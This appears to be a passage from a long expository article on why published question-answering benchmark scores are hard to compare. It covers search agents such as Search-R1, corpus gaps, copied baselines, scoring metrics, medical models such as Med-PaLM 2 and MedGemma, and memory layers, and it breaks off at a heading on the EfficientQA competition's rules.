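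Missing baseline code, the obstacle in the DPR case, is still a problem. MetaRAG is a question-answering system that checks its own reasoning and decides whether to search again. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the original paper released neither the code nor the prompts for its baselines and did not describe how it had adapted them. The replicators had to set up eight baselines themselves, using one fixed prompt style for all of them. If their scores differ from the published ones, nobody can tell whether the original baselines were weak or the new ones were just set up differently.

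## Search agents tested under different conditions

Search agents write their own queries and decide when to stop searching. Papers on them can therefore differ in how the agent is trained, how many searches it is allowed and how it must phrase a request, as well as in the searched text and the metric. The usual baseline is an agent called Search-R1, which has quite different scores on the same benchmark in different published tables.

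### How Search-R1 works

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to alternate between reasoning and searching. When the model needs a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. The software pauses the model, runs the query, pastes in the three best passages and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model marks a final answer or reaches the step limit.

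In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues give an example question that asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The agent searched for the perfume, learned that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It searched once more to confirm the location. A model trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

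Search-R1 learns by reinforcement learning. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise, with no separate credit for a good query. In GRPO, one of the paper's two training methods, the model tries each question several times, and the software scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

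Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. PPO, the other method, uses a second model's prediction of the reward instead of the group average.

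The retrieved passages appear in the same text as the model's own words. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the training calculation so that the model would not learn to imitate them. Without this exclusion, the average score of their seven-billion-parameter agent was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

*ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also uses GRPO and trains the model without example reasoning. Two later agents, ZeroSearch and AutoRefine, appear repeatedly as baselines. ZeroSearch trains with a language model that imitates a search engine, and AutoRefine extracts the useful facts from each set of results before it continues.

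### The usual setup

Many of these papers follow the setup of Jin and colleagues. The starting model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with three or seven billion parameters, in either its base or its instruction-trained ("instruct") version. The agent uses the dense retriever E5 to search the 2018 Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues prepared for DPR, and gets three passages per query.

Training uses Natural Questions, where most questions need a single fact, and HotpotQA, where they need several. The test also includes TriviaQA and PopQA, where most questions need a single fact, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where they need several. PopQA supplies 14,267 of the 51,713 test questions and Bamboogle only 125.

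### Gaps in the 2018 Wikipedia text

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, studied how much the corpus and the training choices affect scores. They reimplemented four training methods in one codebase and ran each on the same 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They tested on 4,125 questions from five of the seven benchmarks. By default, the model was Qwen3-8B and could search up to four times per question. Each score averages four answers per question, which reduces chance variation between answers but not between training runs.

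The three training datasets identify the Wikipedia documents that support each answer. Zhao and colleagues found that 295,331 of these documents were missing from the 2018 corpus. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had evidence that no search could retrieve.

Such questions affect training only when a model answers them correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The model trained with Search-R1's method answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. It was right every time on 831, so those had no effect on training. On the other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, its results were mixed, so training reinforced lucky guesses as if they were good searches. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 questions with mixed results.

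Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained all four methods. The table shows the share of all 4,125 test questions answered with an exact match.

| Method | Trained and tested on the original corpus | Trained on the original, tested on the repaired corpus | Trained and tested on the repaired corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| IGPO | 36.4% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
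| GiGPO | 36.9% | 44.1% | 47.2% |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

The paper concludes that repairing the corpus raised scores more than the choice of training method did. When all the agents searched the repaired corpus at test time, those also trained on it scored 2.1 to 5.8 points higher than those trained on the original. The best and worst methods trained on the repaired corpus were 4.9 points apart, so the gain from the repair was larger than the gap between methods for Search-R1 and IGPO, but smaller for GiGPO and Tree-GRPO. The conclusion fits the original corpus better, because all four methods were within 1.1 points of one another there, a gap that could well be chance. Search-R1 ranked third on the original corpus and first on the repaired one.

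The text searched during the test matters even more when comparing published scores. Agents trained on the original corpus gained 6.8 to 7.5 points just from searching the repaired one. As with the two versions of MS MARCO, mixing scores from the two corpora could therefore produce an apparent gain of that size. The effect also varies by benchmark. When trained and tested with the repaired corpus, Search-R1 gained 26.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 0.4 on Bamboogle, whose documents the repair did not cover.

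The repaired corpus is probably somewhat easier to search than a complete Wikipedia, because the team added only documents that support answers to benchmark questions.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues dropped the questions with missing evidence from training. The choice of training corpus then changed scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, which supports their explanation. Search-R1 scored about 46% in this experiment, between the 43.7% and 49.5% in the table. Removing the misleading questions therefore seems to account for a little under half of its 5.8-point gain. The rest probably came from having more answerable questions to train on.

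### Rewards, request formats and search limits

Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. The other three methods also estimate which steps helped. GiGPO compares the steps the model took from similar situations in different attempts. IGPO rewards a search if its results raise the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Tree-GRPO restarts an attempt several times from a midpoint and compares the branches.

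Zhao and colleagues tested all four with three models and two formats for search requests. One format was Search-R1's pair of markers. The other was Hermes, a structured format the Qwen instruct models had already learned. All these agents used the repaired corpus.

| Model and request format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
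| Qwen3-8B, markers | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, markers | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, markers | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

Search-R1, the simplest method, came first in three of the five settings. Changing the request format alone moved its score by 7.1 points on Qwen3-8B and 5.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B instruct, more than most of the gaps between methods. A new method tested in the Hermes format would therefore have an advantage over a Search-R1 baseline that used markers. Having the agent collect text on 512 questions between updates, instead of 32, lowered Search-R1's score on Qwen3-8B from 49.5% to 43.1%.

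Rewarding individual steps changed how the agents searched but did not always improve their searches. Zhao and colleagues gave trained and untrained models the same search history and compared their next queries. Training with GiGPO raised the share of supporting documents found from 40.0% to 49.6%. The other three methods lowered this share, with a drop of 4.5 points for Search-R1. But Search-R1 retrieved fewer documents it had already seen after training, while IGPO and Tree-GRPO retrieved more.

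The search limit had the most dramatic effect. These are scores for Qwen3-8B agents with different limits in training and testing:

| Limit in training | Limit in the test | Search-R1 | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| 8 | 8 | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| 8 | 4 | 21.0% | 43.4% |
| 32 | 32 | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 4 | 22.1% | 42.9% |

Allowing more searches in training didn't help either Search-R1 or GiGPO. Allowing more in the test than in training added at most about half a point. But an agent trained with Search-R1's method and a limit of eight searches lost more than half its score when the test allowed only four. It had learned to search four times on average, so the lower limit often stopped it before it answered. GiGPO's agent searched only 1.4 times on average, and its score didn't drop.

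A team that runs a rival's released agent under its own, lower search limit could therefore badly understate the rival's ability. Limits vary between papers. Li and colleagues allow five searches in their paper on the agent SE-Search, and *HindSearch* allows at most four turns. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation*, which introduces the agent FactAgent, allows eight rounds, including the answer.

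The study covers only four methods. Its agents all searched a local corpus because web searches across about 100 training runs would have cost too much.

### One baseline with scores from 33% to 42%

Even papers that start from the same small model report different scores for Search-R1. Li and colleagues list an exact-match score of 42.1% on Natural Questions for Search-R1 with three billion parameters, while *R²-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists 32.9%. *R²-Searcher* also lists an F1 score of 41.8% for Search-R1, so a reader who took the wrong column would think that the two papers nearly agreed.

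Some of the variation begins with Search-R1's own paper, which reports four versions of the three-billion-parameter agent. Their scores also changed between March 2025 and the final version. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| Starting model and training method | March 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Base, GRPO | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| Instruct, GRPO | 40.9% | 39.7% |
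| Base, PPO | 34.1% | 40.6% |
| Instruct, PPO | 32.3% | 34.1% |

Search-R1's reported lead over ordinary retrieval with a seven-billion-parameter model grew from 26% to 41% between the versions, because its scores improved and those of the eight baselines did not change.

Later papers have chosen different rows:

| Paper | Search-R1 on Natural Questions | Average over seven benchmarks | Apparent origin |
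|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main table | 42.1% (base), 39.7% (instruct) | 31.2%, 33.6% | copied, GRPO |
| Li and colleagues, table of components | 42.4% | 34.4% | their own run |
| *HindSearch* | 42.1% (base), 39.7% (instruct) | 31.2%, 33.6% | copied, GRPO |
| *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* | 34.1% (instruct) | 37.7%, pooled | copied, PPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32.9% (base) | 31.0% | their own run |

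The copied rows match the final version of Search-R1's paper on all seven benchmarks. Which row an agent is compared with can change the conclusion. On Natural Questions, Qian and colleagues' agent Dr. Free scored below the GRPO instruct row but would have scored 3.6 points above the PPO instruct row.

The 42.1% and 32.9% scores are both for the base version of the model, and both setups return three passages per query, so neither the starting model nor the number of passages explains the gap. Zhang and colleagues cut the retrieved text off at 768 tokens, but three passages of about 100 words would normally fit. They also limited the agent to three searches, which should matter little on a benchmark of mostly single-fact questions.

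The most important difference seems to be that Li and colleagues copied the published score, while Zhang and colleagues retrained the agent for 200 steps, with six attempts per question. But training can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler baseline, which searches once and passes the results to the untrained instruct model, fell by almost as much. It scored 34.8% on Natural Questions in Search-R1's paper and 26.0% in Zhang and colleagues' table. Without search, the model scored 10.6% and 11.8% respectively, so the loss probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues' setup finds passages or presents them to the model. That would have lowered the scores of every agent in their table, including their own.

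Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the copied base row (31.2%) and the rerun (31.0%) look almost the same, because the rerun did much better on Bamboogle (25.6% against 12.8%) and Bamboogle's 125 questions count as much as PopQA's 14,267. If each question counts equally, the copied row averages 38.3% and the rerun 35.6%.

Copying scores can also enlarge a new system's lead. Li and colleagues report that SE-Search beats Search-R1 by 10.8 points on average, using the copied base row. The lead is 6.6 points in their component table, which starts from Search-R1 and adds one part of SE-Search at a time.

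The averaging method can change which agent ranks first. In the FactAgent paper's pooled average, FactAgent leads GiGPO by 45.4% to 42.7% among the three-billion-parameter agents. A plain average of the same seven scores puts GiGPO ahead, 42.1% to 40.3%. The reversal depends on Bamboogle, where the paper lists GiGPO at 64.1% and FactAgent at 32.8%. The same reversal occurs among the seven-billion-parameter agents. There the paper lists GiGPO at 68.9% on Bamboogle, whereas Zhao and colleagues' two GiGPO agents built on the same instruct model scored 38.8% and 41.6%, though with different training questions.

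### Google or saved Wikipedia passages

According to the FactAgent paper, ZeroSearch and ReSearch used Google Search, while the other methods in its table searched the 2018 Wikipedia passages. The paper presents FactAgent's higher average as more impressive because of this difference, which assumes that Google is an advantage. That is uncertain. Google covers far more text and may return leaked answers, but the benchmarks' reference answers are years old and newer pages may contradict them. In *UniACE*, Zhu and colleagues' models scored lower on the live web than on saved pages.

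Papers also disagree about which baselines used Google. *HindSearch* lists ReSearch among methods that searched the 2018 passages. It reports a score of 36.5% on Natural Questions for ReSearch with the three-billion-parameter instruct model, while the FactAgent paper reports 20.4%. Its ReSearch scores match Li and colleagues' on all seven benchmarks, so the two papers probably took them from the same source. The tables don't show whether the search source, the training or something else caused the 16-point gap.

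ZeroSearch's scores show how such a mismatch can affect comparisons. Li and colleagues report 43.0% on Natural Questions for the base version, in a table they describe as using one retriever and corpus. Zhang and colleagues report 34.5% for it in a table where the agents searched local passages. *HindSearch* leaves ZeroSearch out of its main table on the grounds that a direct comparison would require the same retriever and reward.

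### Exact match, looser matching and language-model judges

Some papers score answers by exact match, but *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) uses cover exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. For example, "The singer was born in McComb, Mississippi" would be wrong by exact match but right by cover exact match. The weakness of the looser rule is that it would also accept an answer that named McComb along with two other towns.

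Search-R1 with seven billion parameters scores 61.2% on Natural Questions by cover exact match in another paper's table. In its own paper, the instruct version scored 39.3% or 42.9% by exact match, depending on the training method. The scores in the two papers come from different training runs, so the metric may not account for the whole gap of about 20 points. Still, anyone who compared a cover exact match score with copied exact-match baselines would see a very large improvement, mostly due to the scoring rule.

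Other researchers use a language model to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference, as Yang, Zang and colleagues did in *Beyond Reasoning*. A judge can accept "NYC" for "New York City", which both matching rules reject, and can reject an answer that lists several candidates. The decisions depend on the model and its instructions, so two papers that both use a judge may apply different standards. Sun and colleagues used a judge only to check the agent's intermediate conclusions.

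### Rerunning the baselines in one codebase

Rerunning every method under one setup removes many of these mismatches, but it takes a lot of computing power. Each training run by Zhao and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors for 3 to 50 hours.

Some methods ranked differently in Zhao and colleagues' runs. The FactAgent paper lists GiGPO 4.5 points ahead of Search-R1 with the seven-billion-parameter instruct model. With the same model, Zhao and colleagues found GiGPO 1.6 points ahead using the marker format and 0.6 points behind using the Hermes format. Search-R1 beat GiGPO in three of their five settings.

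Zhang and colleagues also appear to have retrained the agents in their table. Their averages over the seven benchmarks differ from those that Li and colleagues list for the same agents with the three-billion-parameter base model:

| Agent | Li and colleagues' list | Zhang and colleagues' rerun |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | 40.5% | 35.2% |
| ZeroSearch | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| ReSearch | 31.9% | 31.7% |
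| Search-R1 | 31.2% | 31.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, ZeroSearch fell from second place to last, while ReSearch and Search-R1 barely moved. Their own agent, R²-Searcher, averages 38.1%, which is 2.9 points above AutoRefine in their rerun but 2.4 points below the AutoRefine score in the other paper. *HindSearch* reports an average of 39.4%, ahead of every baseline in its table, but the table omits AutoRefine, which Li and colleagues list at 39.6% for the instruct model that *HindSearch* used.

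Zhao and colleagues' reruns are more persuasive because the team had no agent of its own to promote, although it too had to choose settings for other people's methods. The team used different learning rates for different methods to keep training from collapsing, and IGPO still did very badly on the base model.

Sun and colleagues say that they implemented all their baselines in one codebase, with the same retriever, training data and search limit. Their agent came first with 69.3%, ahead of HiPRAG (67.2%), whose training also rewards individual steps, and Search-R1 (60.4%). Sun and colleagues don't compare this ranking with published ones.

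Some of Sun and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile with earlier results. In their table, the seven-billion-parameter model without search scores 26.8% on TriviaQA by cover exact match, while Jin and colleagues report 40.8% by exact match. Cover exact match can't give the lower score on the same answers, because every exact match also contains the reference answer. On HotpotQA, the same model scores 58.7% in Sun and colleagues' table and 18.3% in Jin and colleagues'. Different prompts or scores entered in the wrong columns might explain part of this.

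## Specialised systems against larger general models

In papers on search agents, the new agent and its baselines usually run on models of similar size. Other papers compare a system trained for question answering with a general-purpose model that has ten or a hundred times as many parameters. The systems then differ in model scale as well as in training and access to a corpus.

### GPT-3 against RAG and T5

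*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-3 received a prompt containing 64 solved examples from the benchmark's training set, but it had not been trained on the question-answering benchmarks. The paper compared its scores with published ones for RAG and T5-11B, two of the systems that Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel tested for overlap. T5-11B appears twice because Roberts and colleagues gave one version extra pretraining on filling in missing names and dates.

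| System | Parameters | Searches Wikipedia | Trained on the benchmark | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | no | 71.2% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| RAG | 0.6 billion, plus an index | yes | yes | 68.0% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| T5-11B, extra pretraining | 11 billion | no | yes | 60.5% | 36.6% | 44.7% |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | no | yes | 50.1% | 34.5% | 37.4% |

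GPT-3 scores highest on TriviaQA, by 3.2 points, but lowest on Natural Questions, 14.6 points behind RAG. On WebQuestions, RAG and the better T5 model are 0.8 points apart, well within chance error for 2,032 questions.

The table doesn't show what causes the differences in scores, because GPT-3 differs from each of the other models in several ways at once. It has 16 times as many parameters as T5-11B, but T5-11B was trained on questions from the benchmarks' training sets. RAG was too, and it can also look up answers. Training on Natural Questions particularly helps, since about a third of its test questions have a paraphrase in the training set.

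RAG's size depends on whether its index is counted. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) reports 626 million trainable parameters, plus an index of 15.3 billion numbers that represent 21 million Wikipedia passages. With the index included, RAG is larger than T5-11B. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) lists the sizes of the text generator, the retriever and the index separately for its own system and its baselines, so readers can choose which parts to include in the total.

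RAG has two TriviaQA scores: 68.0% on the official Wikipedia test set and 56.8% on the questions that open-domain papers normally use. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" correctly uses the 68.0% score, because the T5 scores and GPT-3's 71.2% also come from the official test set. Using 56.8% would have made GPT-3's lead over RAG look like 14 points instead of 3.

Contamination could also have helped GPT-3. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) suggests that GPT-3's web training data may have included most of TriviaQA's test questions and answers. This is a guess, but TriviaQA is the one benchmark that GPT-3 won. OpenAI's team knew that some benchmark text remained in the training data but couldn't afford to retrain the model.

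### Separating size, training and retrieval

OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3, which help to isolate the effect of scale. The 13-billion-parameter version was given the same 64 examples and is close in size to T5-11B.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 71.2% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 57.5% | 21.0% | 33.5% |
| T5-11B, without extra pretraining | 50.1% | 34.5% | 37.4% |

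Increasing GPT-3 from 13 to 175 billion parameters raised its scores by 8 to 14 points. T5-11B is similar in size to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but scores 13.5 points higher on Natural Questions and 7.4 points lower on TriviaQA. Training on the benchmark therefore seems to matter most on Natural Questions, though the two models also differ in design and pretraining data. The 13-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score comes from the development questions, but this probably makes little difference, since the largest GPT-3 scored 71.2% on both the development and test questions.

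The RAG paper compares its retrieval system with T5-large, a closed-book model with 770 million parameters. On Natural Questions, T5-large scored 28.9% and RAG scored 44.5%. This is good evidence that retrieval helps a small model, provided the retrieval index is not counted as part of the model's size.

Later models showed that the number of parameters is a poor guide to question-answering scores even among general-purpose models. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, is larger than GPT-3 but scored 20.1% on Natural Questions with one example in the prompt, against GPT-3's 23.0%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) tentatively attributes the gap to GPT-3 having trained on 50% more examples from Wikipedia. Gopher also tended to add extra information to its answers, and the scoring rule rejected many correct ones. In *LLaMA* (2023), a model from Meta with only 13 billion parameters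 was competitive with GPT-3 on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

Medicine provides a later example of this comparison. Its main benchmark is MedQA, whose 1,273 four-option test questions imitate the US medical licensing exam. Google tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) used a method called ensemble refinement, in which the model first writes 11 answers with reasoning. It then reads all 11 and writes a refined answer, doing this 33 times. The final answer is the most common of the 33, so each question takes 44 outputs.

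The reply came from Microsoft, with one co-author at OpenAI. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used GPT-4 without any medical tuning and put the effort into the prompt. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

- **Similar examples.** For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
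- **Reasoning written by GPT-4.** Each example includes an explanation that GPT-4 wrote in advance. If the explanation led to the wrong answer, the software discarded the example.
- **Voting.** GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

| Model and method | Outputs per question | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, five examples | 1 | 79.7% |
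| Med-PaLM 2, reasoning and voting | 11 | 83.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 44 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 1 | 81.4% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt | 5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt with 20 examples | 11 | 90.6% |

Google also trained a version of Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA alone, which scored 86.5%, the model's best result. Whether Med-PaLM 2 or GPT-4 ranks higher depends on which scores are compared. Google's paper compared Med-PaLM 2's best score with GPT-4's score from a simple prompt, and Med-PaLM 2 led by 5.1 points. With simple prompts for both models, GPT-4 led by 1.7 points, which could be chance. With the best method for each model, GPT-4 led by 3.7 points, or 4.1 with the larger version of Medprompt.

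Google's table also included an earlier, unreleased version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI finished training it for public use. Given five examples in its prompt, it scored 86.1%, 0.4 points below Med-PaLM 2's best score. So a general model could nearly match the specialised one without elaborate prompting, but this depended on the version of GPT-4.

Nori and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with the expert-written reasoning examples that Google had used for Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 scored 83.8% in a single attempt, about the same as Med-PaLM 2's 83.7% from 11 attempts. This is the closest the two papers come to a matched test, but it doesn't show which model used less computation, because neither company has published its model's size.

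The five calls also leave out those Medprompt makes beforehand, when GPT-4 writes explanations for the training questions. MedQA has 10,178 training questions. If the team processed all of them, that adds about eight calls per test question, for a total of about 13. This is still far fewer than 44, and the average would fall as the system answered more questions.

Medprompt led or tied on all nine medical benchmarks, but some of the margins were small. On PubMedQA, which has 500 questions, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 82.0% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 81.8%, a difference of one question. Google had chosen the best of several methods for each benchmark, while Nori and colleagues used one method throughout. With ensemble refinement, one of Google's methods, Med-PaLM 2 would have scored 75.0% on PubMedQA.

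*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning? Case Study in Medicine* set aside a random 20% of each benchmark until the end to check that its prompt hadn't been fitted to the test questions. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. This checks the prompt design but can't rule out contamination in GPT-4's pretraining data.

A newer general model soon overtook both systems. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. It also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its lead. But it reasons at length before answering, so its token budget also differs from GPT-4's.

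### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Google, Baichuan and others have continued to release medical models, and studies in 2026 compared them with general ones. A medical model usually scores higher than the general model it was built on. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six recent medical models, including three versions of Google's MedGemma, and found gains over their general counterparts on most of its benchmarks. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B improved on their starting models by about 17% and 20% in relative terms.

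The medical models do worse than newer general models. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average score, and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat several larger medical models. A medical model inherits the weaknesses of the model it was built from, so it can quickly fall behind. *Medmarks* left out older medical models for this reason.

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned Llama-3.1-8B did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical vocabulary. For German medicine, however, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that further training on medical text made 7-billion-parameter models competitive with a general model of 24 billion. Their share of wins against it rose about 3.5-fold, but they also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

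The scoring method can exaggerate the benefit of tuning. *MeditronFO* (2026) used HealthBench, on which a language model grades written answers to health questions. Medical tuning raised the score of Apertus, a general model with 70 billion parameters, from 39.4% to 49.3%, but the tuned model wrote longer answers. Adjusting for length lowered the scores to 35.7% and 40.3%, which reduced the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6.

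A medical model's lead over a general one in a closed-book test may disappear once both have access to documents. *MedMeta* (2026) asked MedGemma and the general Gemma model to write the conclusions of medical reviews. Language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher when both models had to rely on memory, but the models' scores did not differ significantly when both received source material.

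### Same model or best configuration

Researchers can compare specialised systems with larger general models fairly in two ways. They can run every method on the same underlying model, which tests whether one method adds more than another at that size. They can also give each method its best configuration, including the model it works best with, to test which complete system performs better.

Med-PaLM 2's best score and the 44 outputs it generates per question both matter to a hospital choosing a system. A researcher studying whether medical tuning works needs to compare Med-PaLM 2 with untuned PaLM 2, because the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

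Comparing each method in its best configuration can mislead, because a team that uses more compute or does more tuning may win with a worse method. Limits on total system size, as in the EfficientQA competition, remove part of that advantage. Comparing methods on a shared model can also mislead, because the choice of model can favour one method. Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of training search agents on the same models, and the ranking changed with the model and the request format. A fair test therefore needs several shared models, ideally of quite different sizes.

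### PaperQA2 on small models

*PaperSearchQA* (2026) shows what can happen when researchers move a system to a shared model. The paper introduces a benchmark of short questions about biomedical research, such as which gene is mutated in a disease, and 16 million paper abstracts to search. Its main experiment uses Search-R1's method to train agents from Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters.

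One of its baselines is PaperQA2, a system for answering questions from full scientific articles. PaperQA2 normally uses large commercial models. The team ran the official code but replaced those models with the two small Qwen models, gave it the same retrieval system as the other methods, and added an instruction to answer with a single term. "Plain retrieval" searches once and passes the results to the model. Search-R1 is the only method in the table trained on the benchmark's 54,907 training questions.

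| Method | All questions, 3B | All questions, 7B | Genetic mutations, 3B | Genetic mutations, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.7% | 27.5% | 12% | 18% |
| Plain retrieval | 32.0% | 36.5% | 40% | 45% |
| PaperQA2 | 32.4% | 37.1% | 20% | 19% |
| Search-R1 | 41.6% | 51.0% | 27% | 26% |

Across all questions, PaperQA2 did about as well as plain retrieval. On questions about genetic mutations, its score was half that of plain retrieval with the three-billion-parameter model and less than half with the seven-billion one. That category has only about 180 questions, 3.6% of the test, but a gap of 20 points or more is too large to be chance.

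PaperQA2 may have done poorly because the models were small. Its instructions were written for stronger models, and a small model may fail to follow them. But Search-R1 was trained for the small models and also did much worse than plain retrieval on these questions. PaperQA2 also did no better with seven billion parameters than with three billion, though seven billion is still small. Perhaps searching once with the original question works best here, because gene and disease names make good search terms and an agent can drop them when it rewrites the query.

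The category scores may be unreliable. Averaging them, weighted by each category's share of the questions, should roughly reproduce the overall score. It does so to within 0.2 points for plain retrieval and the methods without retrieval. For PaperQA2 it gives 28.3% and 31.9%, well below the 32.4% and 37.1% in the main results, and Search-R1's scores fall short by a similar amount. The 2% of questions outside the listed categories can't explain these gaps. The category scores of these two systems may come from different runs than the main results, so the 20% and 19% need to be rechecked before anyone relies on them.

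The comparison is a reasonable test of whether PaperQA2's procedure helps a small model find single facts in abstracts, and overall it hardly helped. It is an unfair test of PaperQA2 as a whole, because the system ran without its usual models, its own retrieval or full articles to read. The team disclosed these changes, but copying the 37.1% into another table as "PaperQA2" would misrepresent the system. Running both PaperQA2 and plain retrieval with a large commercial model as well would have shown whether the procedure needs a stronger model to improve results.

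### Holding size and compute fixed

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) is a controlled comparison of Gemma 3 and MedGemma, both with four billion parameters, on all 1,273 MedQA questions. Each model answered with and without retrieved passages, while the prompts and other settings stayed the same.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
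|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Without retrieval, medical tuning added 6.8 points. MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, and Gemma correctly answered 144 that MedGemma got wrong. McNemar's statistic is therefore (231 − 144 − 1)² ÷ (231 + 144), or 19.7, so the gain is clearly significant. Neither effect of retrieval was significant.

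The result is specific to small models and one set of passages, taken from explanations in another medical benchmark. Buskila sees no reason to think that contamination favoured either model. But a model tuned on medical text seems more likely to have seen exam questions, which could account for part of the 6.8 points. Fixing model size also excludes much stronger models. GPT-4 scored 78.9% on the same benchmark with a plain prompt and no examples, far above either small model.

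In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) controlled for both parameters and compute. They added a large table of stored values to a language model. The model looks up only the few most relevant entries for each token, so the table adds billions of parameters but almost no arithmetic. They compared this model with an ordinary one and with two other designs that add parameters with little extra compute: a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and PEER, which also looks up stored entries.

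| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions (accuracy) | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| Memory table | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Largest memory table | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The first four models do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token, and the three extended ones are close in size. Differences in arithmetic or size therefore can't explain the memory table's 5.5-point lead over the mixture of experts on Natural Questions. Its lead over PEER is much smaller, and PEER used settings chosen for the memory table, which may not be the best ones for PEER.

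The last two rows show why parameter counts alone can mislead. The largest memory model has about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B but scores lower on both benchmarks. Llama 2 7B does ten times as much arithmetic and trained on twice as many tokens. The memory model would therefore look wasteful if compared by parameters but very efficient if compared by arithmetic. Models that do equal arithmetic can also differ in running time, because looking up values is limited by how fast the hardware can read its memory. Berges and colleagues had to write their own code to make lookups six times faster.

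## The EfficientQA competition and its size limits

Parameter counts and the amount of arithmetic are poor measures for comparing a closed-book model with a system that searches a corpus, because the search system keeps most of its information outside the model. The organisers of EfficientQA, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, measured size in bytes instead. *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering* (Choi and Kwiatkowski, 2020) describes the competition as a way to explore the open question of whether a system should store knowledge as readable text or in the parameters of a neural network.

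### The rules

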